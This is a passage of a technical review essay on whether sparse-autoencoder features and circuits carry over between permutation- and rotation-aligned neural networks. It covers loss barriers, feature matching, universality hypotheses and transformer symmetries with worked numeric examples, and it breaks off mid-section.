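# Whether sparse-autoencoder features and circuits transfer between permutation-aligned networks

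## Networks that differ only in their coordinates, sparse autoencoders and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a trained neural network computes its outputs. A researcher typically studies one network, meaning the set of weights that one training run produced. Training the same architecture on the same data with a different random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples, gives a second network that does the task about as well but has very different weights. Part of the difference is only in how the hidden units are ordered, since reordering them along with their connections doesn't change what the network computes. Researchers can often reorder one network's units to match the other's, which brings the two sets of weights close together. It is much less clear whether an explanation of the first network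 then holds for the second. The answer affects how much interpretability work has to be redone after each training run.

### Swapping two neurons

An example network has two inputs, a hidden layer of three neurons and one output. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds a constant called a bias, and applies the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output is a weighted sum of the three results.

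| | Weights on the two inputs | Bias | Weight to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1, 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Neuron 2 | 3, −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Neuron 3 | −2, 1 | 1 | 5 |

For the input (1, 1), neuron 1 gives 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, neuron 2 gives 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and neuron 3 gives −2 + 1 + 1 = 0. The output is 2·3 − 1·1 + 5·0 = 5.

Swapping the first two rows of the table changes the hidden activations from (3, 1, 0) to (1, 3, 0), but the output is still −1·1 + 2·3 + 5·0 = 5. The swap leaves the output unchanged for every other input too, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The outgoing weights must move with their neurons, however. If only the incoming weights and biases are swapped, the output is 2·1 − 1·3 = −1.

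Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, write the general rule with a permutation matrix $P$, a matrix of zeros and ones that reorders the entries of a vector. For a layer with weights $W_\ell$ and biases $b_\ell$, the replacements

$$W'_\ell = P W_\ell, \qquad b'_\ell = P b_\ell, \qquad W'_{\ell+1} = W_{\ell+1} P^\top$$

leave the network's function exactly as it was. The reordering passes through the ReLU because the ReLU treats each neuron separately, and $P^\top$ then undoes it at the entrance to the next layer. Robert Hecht-Nielsen had pointed out this symmetry in 1990. Three neurons allow six orders. For a plain network with three layers of 512 neurons, Ainsworth and colleagues count about $10^{3498}$.

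Training does not favour any of these orders over the others, so the random seed alone determines which one a run ends up with. Two runs will almost never end up with the same order, so knowing what neuron 17 does in one network does not help a researcher predict what neuron 17 does in the other.

Neurons from two training runs fail to match one to one partly because they come in a different order, and partly because the networks divide the work among them differently. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds and searched, for each neuron in one model, for the neuron in each of the others whose activity correlated with it best. The search ignored position, so if the models had differed only in neuron order, every neuron would have had a near-perfect match. As a baseline, the study ran the same search on randomly rotated activations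 and subtracted the result. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, about 1.3 percent, had a correlation more than 0.5 above this baseline. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) found a similar pattern in image classifiers. Even under the best reordering the study found, correlations between paired neurons stayed far from perfect, and widening the networks hardly helped.

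### The straight line between two networks

To check whether a reordering has brought two networks together, researchers usually mix their weights and see whether the mixture still works. Write $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ for the two lists of weights and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, the number that training tries to make small. The loss barrier is the highest loss on the straight line between the two, less the average loss at its ends:

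$$\max_{\lambda \in [0,1]} \mathcal{L}\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A + \lambda\theta_B\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_A) + \mathcal{L}(\theta_B)\big).$$

Two networks are linearly mode connected when this barrier is close to zero. The measure goes back to *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019), which used classification error instead of loss, tested 30 evenly spaced mixtures, and counted a rise of less than 2 percent as no barrier. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) defines the barrier slightly differently, subtracting an average of the endpoint losses weighted by $\lambda$. This gives the same barrier when the two networks have equal loss.

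The three-neuron network shows why comparing raw weights can be misleading. If the correct answer for the input (1, 1) is 5 and the loss is the squared error, the original network and its swapped copy both have a loss of zero. Halfway between them, neurons 1 and 2 are identical, with input weights of 2 and 0.5, a bias of −0.5 and an output weight of 0.5. Each gives 2, so the network's output falls to 2 and the loss rises to 9. The loss is highest at this point on the straight line between the two networks, so a barrier of 9 separates them even though they compute the same function. Swapping the neurons back removes the barrier. In 2021 Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that, for most networks found by ordinary training, some reordering of the neurons would similarly remove the barrier between any two of them.

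A low barrier is weaker evidence that two networks are alike than it seems. Brown and colleagues found that the barrier between reordered networks fell as the networks got wider, while the correlation between paired neurons stayed nearly flat. The barrier also fell with width when the networks were not reordered. Even averaging a trained network with a random one of the same weight norm did less damage in wider networks. They suggest that wide networks tolerate noise, and that each network's weights act as noise when averaged with the other's. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) likewise reports that the barrier between sufficiently wide networks is nearly zero with or without a permutation. A low barrier therefore shows that the average of the two networks works, but not that a given neuron does the same job in both. This matters for interpretations because they are mostly claims about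 individual parts.

### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons also make awkward units of explanation, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers suspect this happens because a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, and therefore spreads each concept over many of them (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025, *Circuit Tracing*). A sparse autoencoder (SAE), also called a dictionary, is a second network used to separate the concepts again. Researchers train it to reproduce the first network's activations using a long list of components, only a few of which may be active at a time.

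In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the activations often come from the residual stream. This is the vector that the transformer's layers read from and add to at each token position, a token being a word or a piece of one. For an activation $x$ with $d$ numbers and a dictionary of $n$ features, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form:

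$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}.$$

Each feature has one row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and one column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$. Its encoder score is the dot product of its encoder row with the activation minus the bias $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$, plus the feature's own bias. A selection rule turns the scores into coefficients $z$, most of which are zero. Each feature adds its decoder column, called its decoder direction, to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in proportion to its coefficient. There are many more features than dimensions. The public dictionaries for Pythia-70M, a small open language model with a 512-dimensional residual stream, hold 32,768 features and use 16 of them at each position (Li, 2026, *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*).

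With the ReLU rule, every feature with a positive score is active. To keep the number of active features down, training minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$, the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients. The penalty pulls all coefficients towards zero, including those that should be large. Gao and colleagues avoid this with the TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Training then needs no penalty and minimises the reconstruction error alone.

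Under the TopK rule, whether a feature is active depends on the other features' scores. Say $k$ is 2 and four features have scores of 4.0, 2.1, 2.0 and 0.3. The coefficients are 4.0, 2.1, 0 and 0. If the third score rises by 0.2, the third coefficient jumps from 0 to 2.2 and the second drops from 2.1 to 0. Li defines a feature's margin as the distance its score has to move, with the other scores fixed, before the feature switches on or off. The margin is positive if the feature is on and negative if it is off, so before the change the second feature had a margin of 0.1 and the third a margin of −0.1. Under the ReLU rule, the margin is the score itself, and the coefficient changes without a jump as the score crosses zero. Margins matter for transfer because two aligned networks never have exactly the same activations, and a small discrepancy can change which features a TopK dictionary selects.

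The usual measure of how well a dictionary fits is explained variance (EV). It compares the reconstruction error with the error of always predicting the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|x_i - \bar{x}\|^2}.$$

A perfect reconstruction has an EV of 1, and predicting the mean gives 0. If the activations are the numbers 1, 2 and 3, reconstructing them as 1.1, 2 and 2.9 gives an EV of 0.99, while reconstructing them as 3, 2 and 1 gives −3. A negative EV means that the dictionary does worse than predicting the mean, which can easily happen on activations it was never trained on. For comparison, the two public Pythia-70M dictionaries that Li uses most reach about 0.88 and 0.85 on their own network. A high EV does not guarantee that the features are meaningful. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with a single active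 feature could reconstruct everything perfectly and still have no interesting structure.

### Matching features and fitting rotations

To compare two dictionaries feature by feature, most researchers look at decoder directions. The decoder cosine of features $i$ and $j$ is the cosine of the angle between their directions $d_i$ and $d_j$:

$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d_j\|}.$$

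Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A common cutoff for calling two features the same is 0.7, which *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) adopts. That corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, which is far above chance in 512 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero and the closest of 32,768 random candidates reaches only about 0.2. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) is stricter and counts a feature as shared only if its encoder row and its decoder direction both match the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses absolute values, so opposite directions also count as similar. Percentages of "shared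 features" from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

Computing such a percentage requires first pairing the features of the two dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose point out that a dictionary's hidden layer has the same symmetry as the three-neuron network, since shuffling the encoder rows and decoder columns together gives the same features in a different order. Hungarian matching finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose feature A1 has a cosine of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has 0.85 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Taking the best pair first joins A1 to B1 and leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 1.0. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65.

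The algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the number of features. EleutherAI, the research group that released the Pythia models, needed 8 hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory to match two dictionaries of 131,000 features. Some researchers therefore match each feature to its nearest neighbour, even if several features share the same one. The choice of method seems to matter little in practice. Gerasimov and colleagues tried both, and the resulting sets of matched features overlapped by about 98 percent. Matching neurons poses the same sort of assignment problem, and Ainsworth and colleagues can pair them by how similarly they activate on the same data.

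A permutation suits neurons because the ReLU acts on each one separately. Rotate the pair of values (3, 1) by a quarter turn before the ReLU and it becomes (−1, 3), from which the ReLU deletes the −1. The residual stream has no such function acting on its individual coordinates, so a transformer allows rotations there as well as reorderings of neurons and attention heads. To estimate the rotation between two networks, researchers run the same text through both, put the activations into two matrices $A_0$ and $A_N$ with one row per token, subtract the means, and solve the Procrustes problem

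$$R = \arg\min_{O^\top O = I} \|A_N O - A_0\|_F .$$

Orthogonal Procrustes finds the orthogonal matrix, one that preserves lengths and angles, that brings the second set of vectors (the rows of $A_N$) closest to the first (the rows of $A_0$) in squared distance. This matrix is $R = UV^\top$, where $A_N^\top A_0 = U \Sigma V^\top$ is a singular value decomposition. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, fits such a matrix to a single batch of activations for each pair of networks. Permutation matrices are also orthogonal, so the Procrustes search includes every reordering of coordinates and many other transformations. Because the matrix is fitted to activations, the fit leaves open whether the networks' weights match after the same rotation.

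### Circuits and attribution graphs

Features describe what a network represents at one point. A circuit is a subset of the network's components, with the connections between them, that researchers believe produces a particular behaviour.

The best-known example involves two attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information from one token position to another. When token A has appeared earlier, followed by token B, and then appears again, the pair makes B more likely as the next token. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", for example, it makes "sat" more likely. As Olsson, Elhage and colleagues explain in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), a head in an earlier layer copies into each position some information about the token just before it, so the position of B contains information about A. A head in a later layer, called the induction head, uses that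 information to attend from the second A to B, and raises the probability of B. One layer would not be enough because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) notes, B and the second A initially have no information in common.

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by what it does on repeated sequences of random tokens. It must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and it must raise the attended token's probability. The definition doesn't depend on the head's position in the network or its weights, so researchers can apply it to a newly trained network without aligning that network to another. For the same reason, finding induction heads in two networks establishes less than a correspondence between their weights would.

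Circuits can also consist of features. In an attribution graph, the nodes are active features, and the edges estimate how strongly each feature at one layer affects each feature at a later one. Li writes all the edges between two layers as one matrix product, $W = EJD$. The columns of $D$ are the earlier dictionary's decoder directions, the rows of $E$ are the later dictionary's encoder rows, and $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the network's computation between the two layers. When an earlier feature's coefficient changes slightly, $D$ gives the change in the activation along that feature's decoder direction, $J$ gives the resulting change at the later layer, and $E$ projects that change onto each later feature's encoder row. Ameisen and colleagues multiply each entry of $W$ by the earlier feature's current activity to get the edge's weight.

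Their graphs use transcoders, relatives of the SAE that predict the output of a transformer's feed-forward blocks instead of reconstructing an activation. They also hold the attention patterns fixed, so a graph traces the information that moved between positions without explaining why the attention heads moved it. Each graph describes one prompt, and only approximately, because derivatives describe small changes and interventions are often large. On five public pairs of TopK dictionaries, Li switched off one feature at a time, which changed the set of features that the next layer's dictionary selected in 74 to 89 percent of cases. Standard attribution graphs miss these changes because they hold the selection fixed.

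### A new network or a new description

The network and its dictionary are both trained from random starting values, so "trained with a different seed" can refer to either one. Changing the model seed gives a new network with its own weights and internal coordinates, while changing the dictionary seed gives a new description of the same network.

McCann varies the model seed, using nine public training runs of Pythia-70m. Gerasimov and colleagues vary the dictionary seed, and their main experiment trains 96 dictionaries on the activations of one layer of one GPT-2 model. Paulo and Belrose also vary the dictionary seed. They keep the network, the data and the order of the data fixed, and still find many features in one dictionary that have no counterpart in the other.

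That last result complicates comparing networks by training a new dictionary on each and counting the matching features, because this changes both the network's seed and the dictionary's seed. Suppose 60 percent of the features match. The difference between the networks explains little of the remaining 40 percent if two dictionaries trained on the first network would match at only 65 percent, but most of it if they would match at 95 percent. Running one dictionary on both networks avoids this problem, provided the networks' coordinates have first been aligned.

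Suppose two networks, A and B, have the same architecture and training data but different model seeds. A researcher reorders and rotates B in ways that leave its function unchanged, bringing its weights as close as possible to A's. The transformed network is B's aligned twin, and the researcher measures the loss barrier that remains between it and A. If the researcher then runs a dictionary trained on A, unaltered, on the twin, does its explained variance stay near its value on A? Do its features respond to the same inputs, and does changing one of them have the same effect on the output? If the researcher has found a circuit in A, do the corresponding components in the twin carry out the same behaviour?

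## Three views on what carries over between trained networks

Whether researchers expect features and circuits to transfer to the aligned network depends on what they think features and circuits are. Some think two similarly trained networks contain the same features and circuits in different coordinates. Others think a dictionary is one of many workable ways to divide up the activations, so there may be no definite set of features to look for in the second network. A third group thinks training reproduces larger structures, such as subspaces and algorithms, while the individual features and components inside them vary.

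### The same features in different coordinates

The universality hypothesis is the idea that separately trained networks contain the same parts. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Zoom In* as one of three deliberately speculative claims. The claims were that features, which they identified with directions in a layer's activations, are the basic units of a network, that weights connect features into circuits, and that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks".

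Olah and colleagues start from the first layer of image classifiers, which researchers generally agree learns filters for edges and stripes at particular angles. If later layers also contain meaningful features, it would be odd for only the first layer's features to recur across networks. And if the same features form in several successive layers, it would be natural for similar weights to connect them. Olah and colleagues had seen detectors for curves, and for boundaries between coarse and fine patterns, in several architectures, but they called this evidence anecdotal. For better evidence, they said, a researcher would have to characterise several features, show that the same features form in many networks, and then show that the same weights connect them. Correlated activity is not enough, because a detector for fur and a detector for dog bodies respond to many of the same images.

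If the hypothesis were true in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table" of features and look for them in each new network. If it were mostly false, they would have to focus on a few important networks "and hope they stop changing every year". Olah and colleagues also allowed for cases in between, where only some lessons transfer.

The hypothesis doesn't specify how to recognise the same feature in two networks. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, separate two obstacles. Features come in a different order in each dictionary, so they pair each feature with the one in the other network whose activity correlates most with its own. Each network also has its own internal coordinates, so they compare the paired features using measures that a rotation leaves unchanged. For example,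 if three features in one network form a right triangle, their partners should form one too, whichever way it is turned. Their cautious hypothesis is that the spaces the features span have a similar shape, though individual features may differ. They also discard many doubtful pairs before scoring, so a high score applies only to features with a plausible partner.

McCann goes further, proposing that trained transformers with a common architecture carry out the same computation, each in its own rotated version of the residual stream's coordinates. In McCann's words, "features and circuits universalise as rotation-equivalence classes". Two directions count as the same feature if the rotation that aligns the two residual streams also maps one direction onto the other. The same rotation has to work for all features, because any single direction can be rotated onto any other. A rotation in 512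 dimensions has 130,816 adjustable numbers, while 32,768 directions have about 16.7 million, so no rotation could line up two unrelated dictionaries by chance. McCann's main evidence is that a rotation fitted to one batch of activations lets one network's dictionary reconstruct another's activations.

McCann predicts that after the rotation, tools defined on activations will transfer better than tools defined on weights or components, because a feed-forward block or an attention head can produce the same outputs with several different settings of its weights. Tools defined on activations include steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a network's behaviour, and dictionaries. The claim is narrower than that of Olah and colleagues, who expected the connecting weights to recur as well, and it fits poorly with McCann's own statement that circuits are universal.

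In a post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann says the rotation account would be refuted if the rotation failed to improve reconstruction for a pair of open-weight models with at least ten billion parameters. The account can easily pass this test because reconstruction without the rotation is often worse than predicting the mean. Passing it also wouldn't show whether individual features respond to the same inputs.

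### A useful way to divide up the activations

Many researchers hope that SAEs can list every feature in a network, which might let them check, for instance, that the network will never lie. Paulo and Belrose point out that this assumes a unique, objective decomposition that SAEs can find. They conclude that an SAE's dictionary is "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" and not a complete list of the features the network uses. The training loss of an SAE has many local optima, so different starting values can lead to different dictionaries. On this view, finding features means choosing useful categories, which can be subdivided further.

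Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, say that a definitive set of features would have to be unique, complete, and atomic, meaning that no feature splits into smaller ones. They illustrate the difficulty of finding such a set with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Describing a blue square takes two active features in a six-feature dictionary, with one feature per colour and one per shape, but only one in a nine-feature dictionary, with one feature per combination.

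The sparsity penalty leads training towards the nine combinations, even though the network in the example built its activations from the six separate parts. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and a blue square contains one unit of each. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the six-feature dictionary uses two coefficients of 1, for a total penalty of 2, while the nine-feature dictionary uses one coefficient of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about 1.41. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits the task, and are unsure whether canonical units exist.

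A mathematical result points the other way. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that every activation has the form

$$f(x) = A\,z(x),$$

where the $M$ columns of $A$ are the directions of "atomic" features and $z(x)$ holds their coefficients, none negative and at most $K$ of them nonzero. They add two conditions. The directions must be distinct enough that no combination of up to $2K$ of them comes close to cancelling out. The inputs must also be rich, which means that every set of $K$ features occurs together, with strengths that vary freely.

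Peng and colleagues then compare the atomic dictionary with any dictionary that reproduces all activations exactly and has similarly distinct directions. Any such dictionary needs at least $K$ active features for some activations. If it has fewer than $M$ features in total, it needs at least $2K$ active features for some activations. If it has exactly $M$ features and never uses more than $K$ at a time, it is the atomic dictionary, perhaps with the features in a different order.

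This is consistent with the nine-feature dictionary, which is exact with one active feature where $K$ is 2 only because the coloured shapes are not rich inputs. Red and blue never occur together, and "blue" and "square" always have the same strength. If some activations were strongly blue and weakly square, a single combined direction could not reconstruct them all. Whether a network has a definite set of features therefore depends partly on how freely concepts vary in its activations, which is an empirical question.

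The theorem concerns perfect dictionaries, but real ones are too small and fit imperfectly. For these, Peng and colleagues prove a "recovery principle". Under suitable sparsity and a well-behaved input distribution, an undersized dictionary with near-optimal loss approximately recovers the most common atoms in its training data. Dictionaries could then share common features but differ in rarer ones. This only partly answers Paulo and Belrose, because training might get stuck at a solution with higher loss. Peng and colleagues tested the principle by varying the size and training data of dictionaries, so their evidence does not cover networks trained from different seeds.

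An arbitrary decomposition could still transfer. If the two networks had identical activations, any dictionary would behave identically on both, even one that described them badly. Successful transfer is therefore evidence that their activations match, but not that the dictionary contains the features either network uses.

### Subspaces and algorithms

Gerasimov and colleagues accept that many individual features fail to reappear when the dictionary seed changes, but they find that the subspaces these features span do reappear. They suggest that the dictionaries often use different axes for the same region of activation space.

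One dictionary might have features along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another along (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. Both sets consist of perpendicular unit vectors and span the same three-dimensional space, but no direction in one has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so the dictionaries share no features at the usual cutoff of 0.7. Both describe the activation (1, 1, 1) with three coefficients of 1, so training on it would not favor either. The activation (1, 0, 0) would favor the first dictionary, which needs only one feature for it. The second would need all three, including one with a negative coefficient, which an SAE does not allow. The ambiguity therefore lasts only if the data rarely isolate single directions, which is again a failure of richness.

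Features can also be unstable across seeds when too many of them share too few dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues built synthetic activations from known features, some pointing in unrelated directions and others all lying in one plane. Dictionaries trained from different seeds recovered the unrelated features individually but the others only as a group. This fits the theorem of Peng and colleagues, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, which violates the theorem's distinctness condition. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way. They also compare dictionaries of one network, so applying the idea to two networks is an extrapolation.

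Large subspaces overlap even when they are unrelated. In a 512-dimensional residual stream, any two 300-dimensional subspaces share at least 88 dimensions. A recurring subspace is therefore informative only if the overlap clearly exceeds the amount expected by chance.

Different networks can learn the same algorithm but carry it out with different features. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two forms of the universality hypothesis. Under strong universality, the same features and circuits arise in all networks trained in similar ways. Under weak universality, networks follow common principles, but each implements them with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

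Addition with wraparound, as on a clock, shows the difference. To add $a$ and $b$ on a clock with five hours, a network can give each candidate answer $c$ the score

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{5}\right),$$

where $k$ is a frequency of 1 or 2. For 3 + 4 the correct answer is 2, which gets the highest possible score of 1 at either frequency. A network using frequency 1 places the numbers around a circle in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, and a network using frequency 2 places them in the order 0, 3, 1, 4, 2. They use the same algorithm with different features. No rotation can turn one arrangement into the other, because rotations preserve distances, and 0 and 1 are neighbours on only one of the circles.

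Chughtai and colleagues found that small networks trained on a broader family of such tasks varied in this way from seed to seed. They conclude that interpreting one network is not enough to understand how others solve the same task. They still think a "periodic table" of features may be possible, but it would list the features that networks can use, and a given network might not contain all of them.

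### What counts as the same mechanism

Two circuits can be alike in one respect and different in another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, names five axes of correspondence:

- functional: components in both networks meet the same definition of a job;
- positional: they sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth;
- developmental: they emerge at the same point in training;
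- relational: they interact with other components in the same way;
- configurational: they occupy similar regions of weight space or activation space.

Trott considers induction heads good candidates for generalising across networks. They meet the same functional definition in models of various sizes, emerge at similar stages of training, tend to sit at similar relative depths, and by definition work with a head that attends to the previous token. Their function is also closely tied to predicting the next token, which is the training objective. Trott thinks only functional correspondence is strictly necessary to say that two circuits implement the same function, though other kinds of correspondence can strengthen the case.

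Permutation alignment matters more for some of these axes than for others. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so the claim that head 5 of layer 3 does a certain job can carry over to another network only after the two networks' heads are matched. A claim about the layer alone doesn't require matching heads, because reordering them never moves one to a different layer.

Researchers might also make alignment unnecessary by running automated tools on every new network. Trott replies that researchers would still need a theory of what makes two networks alike to interpret the results.

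Some of the disagreement between the views comes from using tests of different strength. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *From Plato to Aristotle* about research on whether vision and language models converge on a common representation. They call one criterion stronger than another if every pair of models that meets it also meets the other. For example, stretching the distances between activations without changing their order leaves each input's nearest neighbours the same, so models that fail a test of distances can still pass a test of neighbours. Features matched between sparse-autoencoder dictionaries can also pass one test and fail another. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched features have the same effect on the output when removed, separately from how many have a high decoder cosine.

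The views also differ on factual questions, such as whether activations are sparse sums of features that vary freely enough to determine a single dictionary, and whether two training runs produce the same features. If the runs produce the same features, the networks may differ only by a change of coordinates, but if they don't, as with the two frequencies, no alignment will make the features match. The features could also match while the weights connecting them differ, as McCann expects.

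The holders of the views state only some of the predictions below. The others are inferences from their claims.

| Test | Same features, different coordinates | Useful decomposition | Recurring subspaces and algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of an aligned twin's activations | Nearly as good as on the first network | Good if the activations match, whether or not the features are the network's own | Good, because the same subspaces recur |
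| Firing of single features | The same inputs activate the same features | No definite prediction beyond how well the activations match | Similar for stable features, less so for features that crowd into a shared subspace |
| Effects of ablation | Removing a feature has the same effect in both networks | No guarantee from a matching direction, so each feature needs its own test | More similar for whole subspaces than for single features |
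| Reappearance of circuit components | The same features and connections for Olah and colleagues; weaker agreement between weights and components for McCann | Feature circuits depend on the dictionary; no prediction for attention heads | The same algorithm, with different features or components |

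## Whether permutations are enough to align two networks

These predictions are about aligned networks, so testing them requires a good alignment. For some image classifiers, reordering the neurons is enough. Transformers also need a rotation of the residual stream, and for models that generate text, researchers have so far achieved low loss barriers only by training the alignment directly on the loss.

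### Matching neurons by activity or by weights

Ainsworth and colleagues proposed three ways to find the reordering. The first, activation matching, starts by running the same training examples through both networks. For a layer of $d$ neurons and $n$ examples, the activations fill two $d \times n$ matrices, $Z_A$ and $Z_B$. The best permutation is the one that brings $Z_B$ closest to $Z_A$:

$$P_\ell = \arg\min_P \|Z_A - P Z_B\|_F^2 = \arg\max_P \langle P,\, Z_A Z_B^\top \rangle_F .$$

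The angle brackets mean multiplying two matrices entry by entry and adding up the results. Entry $(i,j)$ of $Z_A Z_B^\top$ is large when neuron $i$ of A and neuron $j$ of B are strongly active on the same examples. Hungarian matching then finds the best pairing, one layer at a time.

Weight matching needs no data and looks for the reordering of B's neurons that brings B's list of weights closest to A's. Reordering doesn't change the sum of the squared weights, so this is the same as maximizing the dot product of the two lists. With a single hidden layer, the score for matching a neuron in A with one in B is the dot product of all their weights. Let A be the three-neuron network from the first example and B a second network with the weights below.

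| | Input weights, bias, output weight | Score with A's neuron 1 | Score with A's neuron 2 | Score with A's neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's neuron 1 | 3, −2, −1, −1 | −3 | 13 | −14 |
| B's neuron 2 | 1, 1, 0, 2 | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| B's neuron 3 | −2, 1, 1, 4 | 8 | −12 | 26 |

A's neuron 1 scores highest with B's neuron 3, but only because that neuron has large weights. The assignment with the highest total, 7 + 13 + 26 = 46, shows that B is a rough copy of A with the first two neurons swapped.

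Deeper networks are harder, because a neuron's outgoing weights lead to other neurons that also need matching. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that with two or more hidden layers the problem is NP-hard, and that no fast algorithm can even guarantee a solution within a constant factor of the best. They therefore hold all layers but one fixed and solve for that one:

$$P_\ell \leftarrow \arg\max_P \big\langle P,\; W^A_\ell P_{\ell-1} (W^B_\ell)^\top + (W^A_{\ell+1})^\top P_{\ell+1} W^B_{\ell+1} \big\rangle_F .$$

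The first term compares incoming weights and the second compares outgoing ones, using the current orders of the neighbouring layers. The algorithm starts from the original order, visits the layers in random sequence and repeats until no layer's order changes, which takes seconds to minutes. It always stops, but the reordering it finds may not be the best one.

The third method uses gradient descent to choose a permutation that lowers the loss of the network halfway between A and the reordered B. It gave the best results by a fairly small margin, but required much more computation.

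All three methods removed the barrier between networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a barrier remained after weight matching for two convolutional architectures, VGG-16 and ResNet20, at their standard width. Widening the ResNets reduced their barrier to zero. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, matching cut the barrier by 67 percent. Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that a wider network would do better.

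A loss barrier that remains after alignment doesn't prove that no suitable permutation exists, because nobody can search them all. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed a pair of solutions that no permutation connects, but ordinary training doesn't seem to produce such pairs. They think permutations are necessary but not the whole explanation, and that other linear maps may relate the activations of two networks. In transformers, some of these maps are exact symmetries.

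### What a transformer allows besides reordering

A researcher can reorder the hidden neurons in a transformer's feed-forward blocks, as in any other network. Some transformers replace these blocks with mixtures of experts, in which a gate chooses among several feed-forward networks for each input. The researcher can also reorder the experts if their gating weights move with them. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2025) reports low barriers between such networks after matching the experts.

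Attention heads allow two kinds of change. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order is arbitrary. Each head also has internal coordinates of its own. To decide how much position $m$ should attend to position $n$, a head multiplies the residual vector $x_m$, written as a row, by a query matrix $W_Q$, multiplies $x_n$ by a key matrix $W_K$, and takes the dot product. Any invertible matrix $M$ can go in between without changing the result:

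$$x_m (W_Q M)(W_K M^{-\top})^\top x_n^\top = x_m W_Q W_K^\top x_n^\top .$$

The same holds for the two matrices that determine what the head copies, the value matrix $W_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$. Individual entries of these matrices therefore mean little, so researchers match heads by comparing the products $W_Q W_K^\top$ and $W_V W_O$, which don't depend on $M$.

Many recent language models use rotary position encodings, which insert a rotation $R_{m-n}$ between $W_Q$ and $W_K^\top$ to mark how far apart the two positions are. $M$ then cancels only if it commutes with every such rotation. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) prove in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that this leaves only matrices that rotate and scale each pair of coordinates separately. For a head with 64 dimensions, the number of adjustable values in $M$ falls from 4,096 to 64. They also prove that, apart from degenerate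 cases, two rotary attention layers that compute the same function differ only by a reordering of heads, these restricted matrices, and arbitrary invertible matrices between $W_V$ and $W_O$.

The residual stream adds the rotation. Each block of a transformer reads a normalised copy of the stream and adds its output back:

$$X_{\ell+1} = X_\ell + F_\ell(N(X_\ell)).$$

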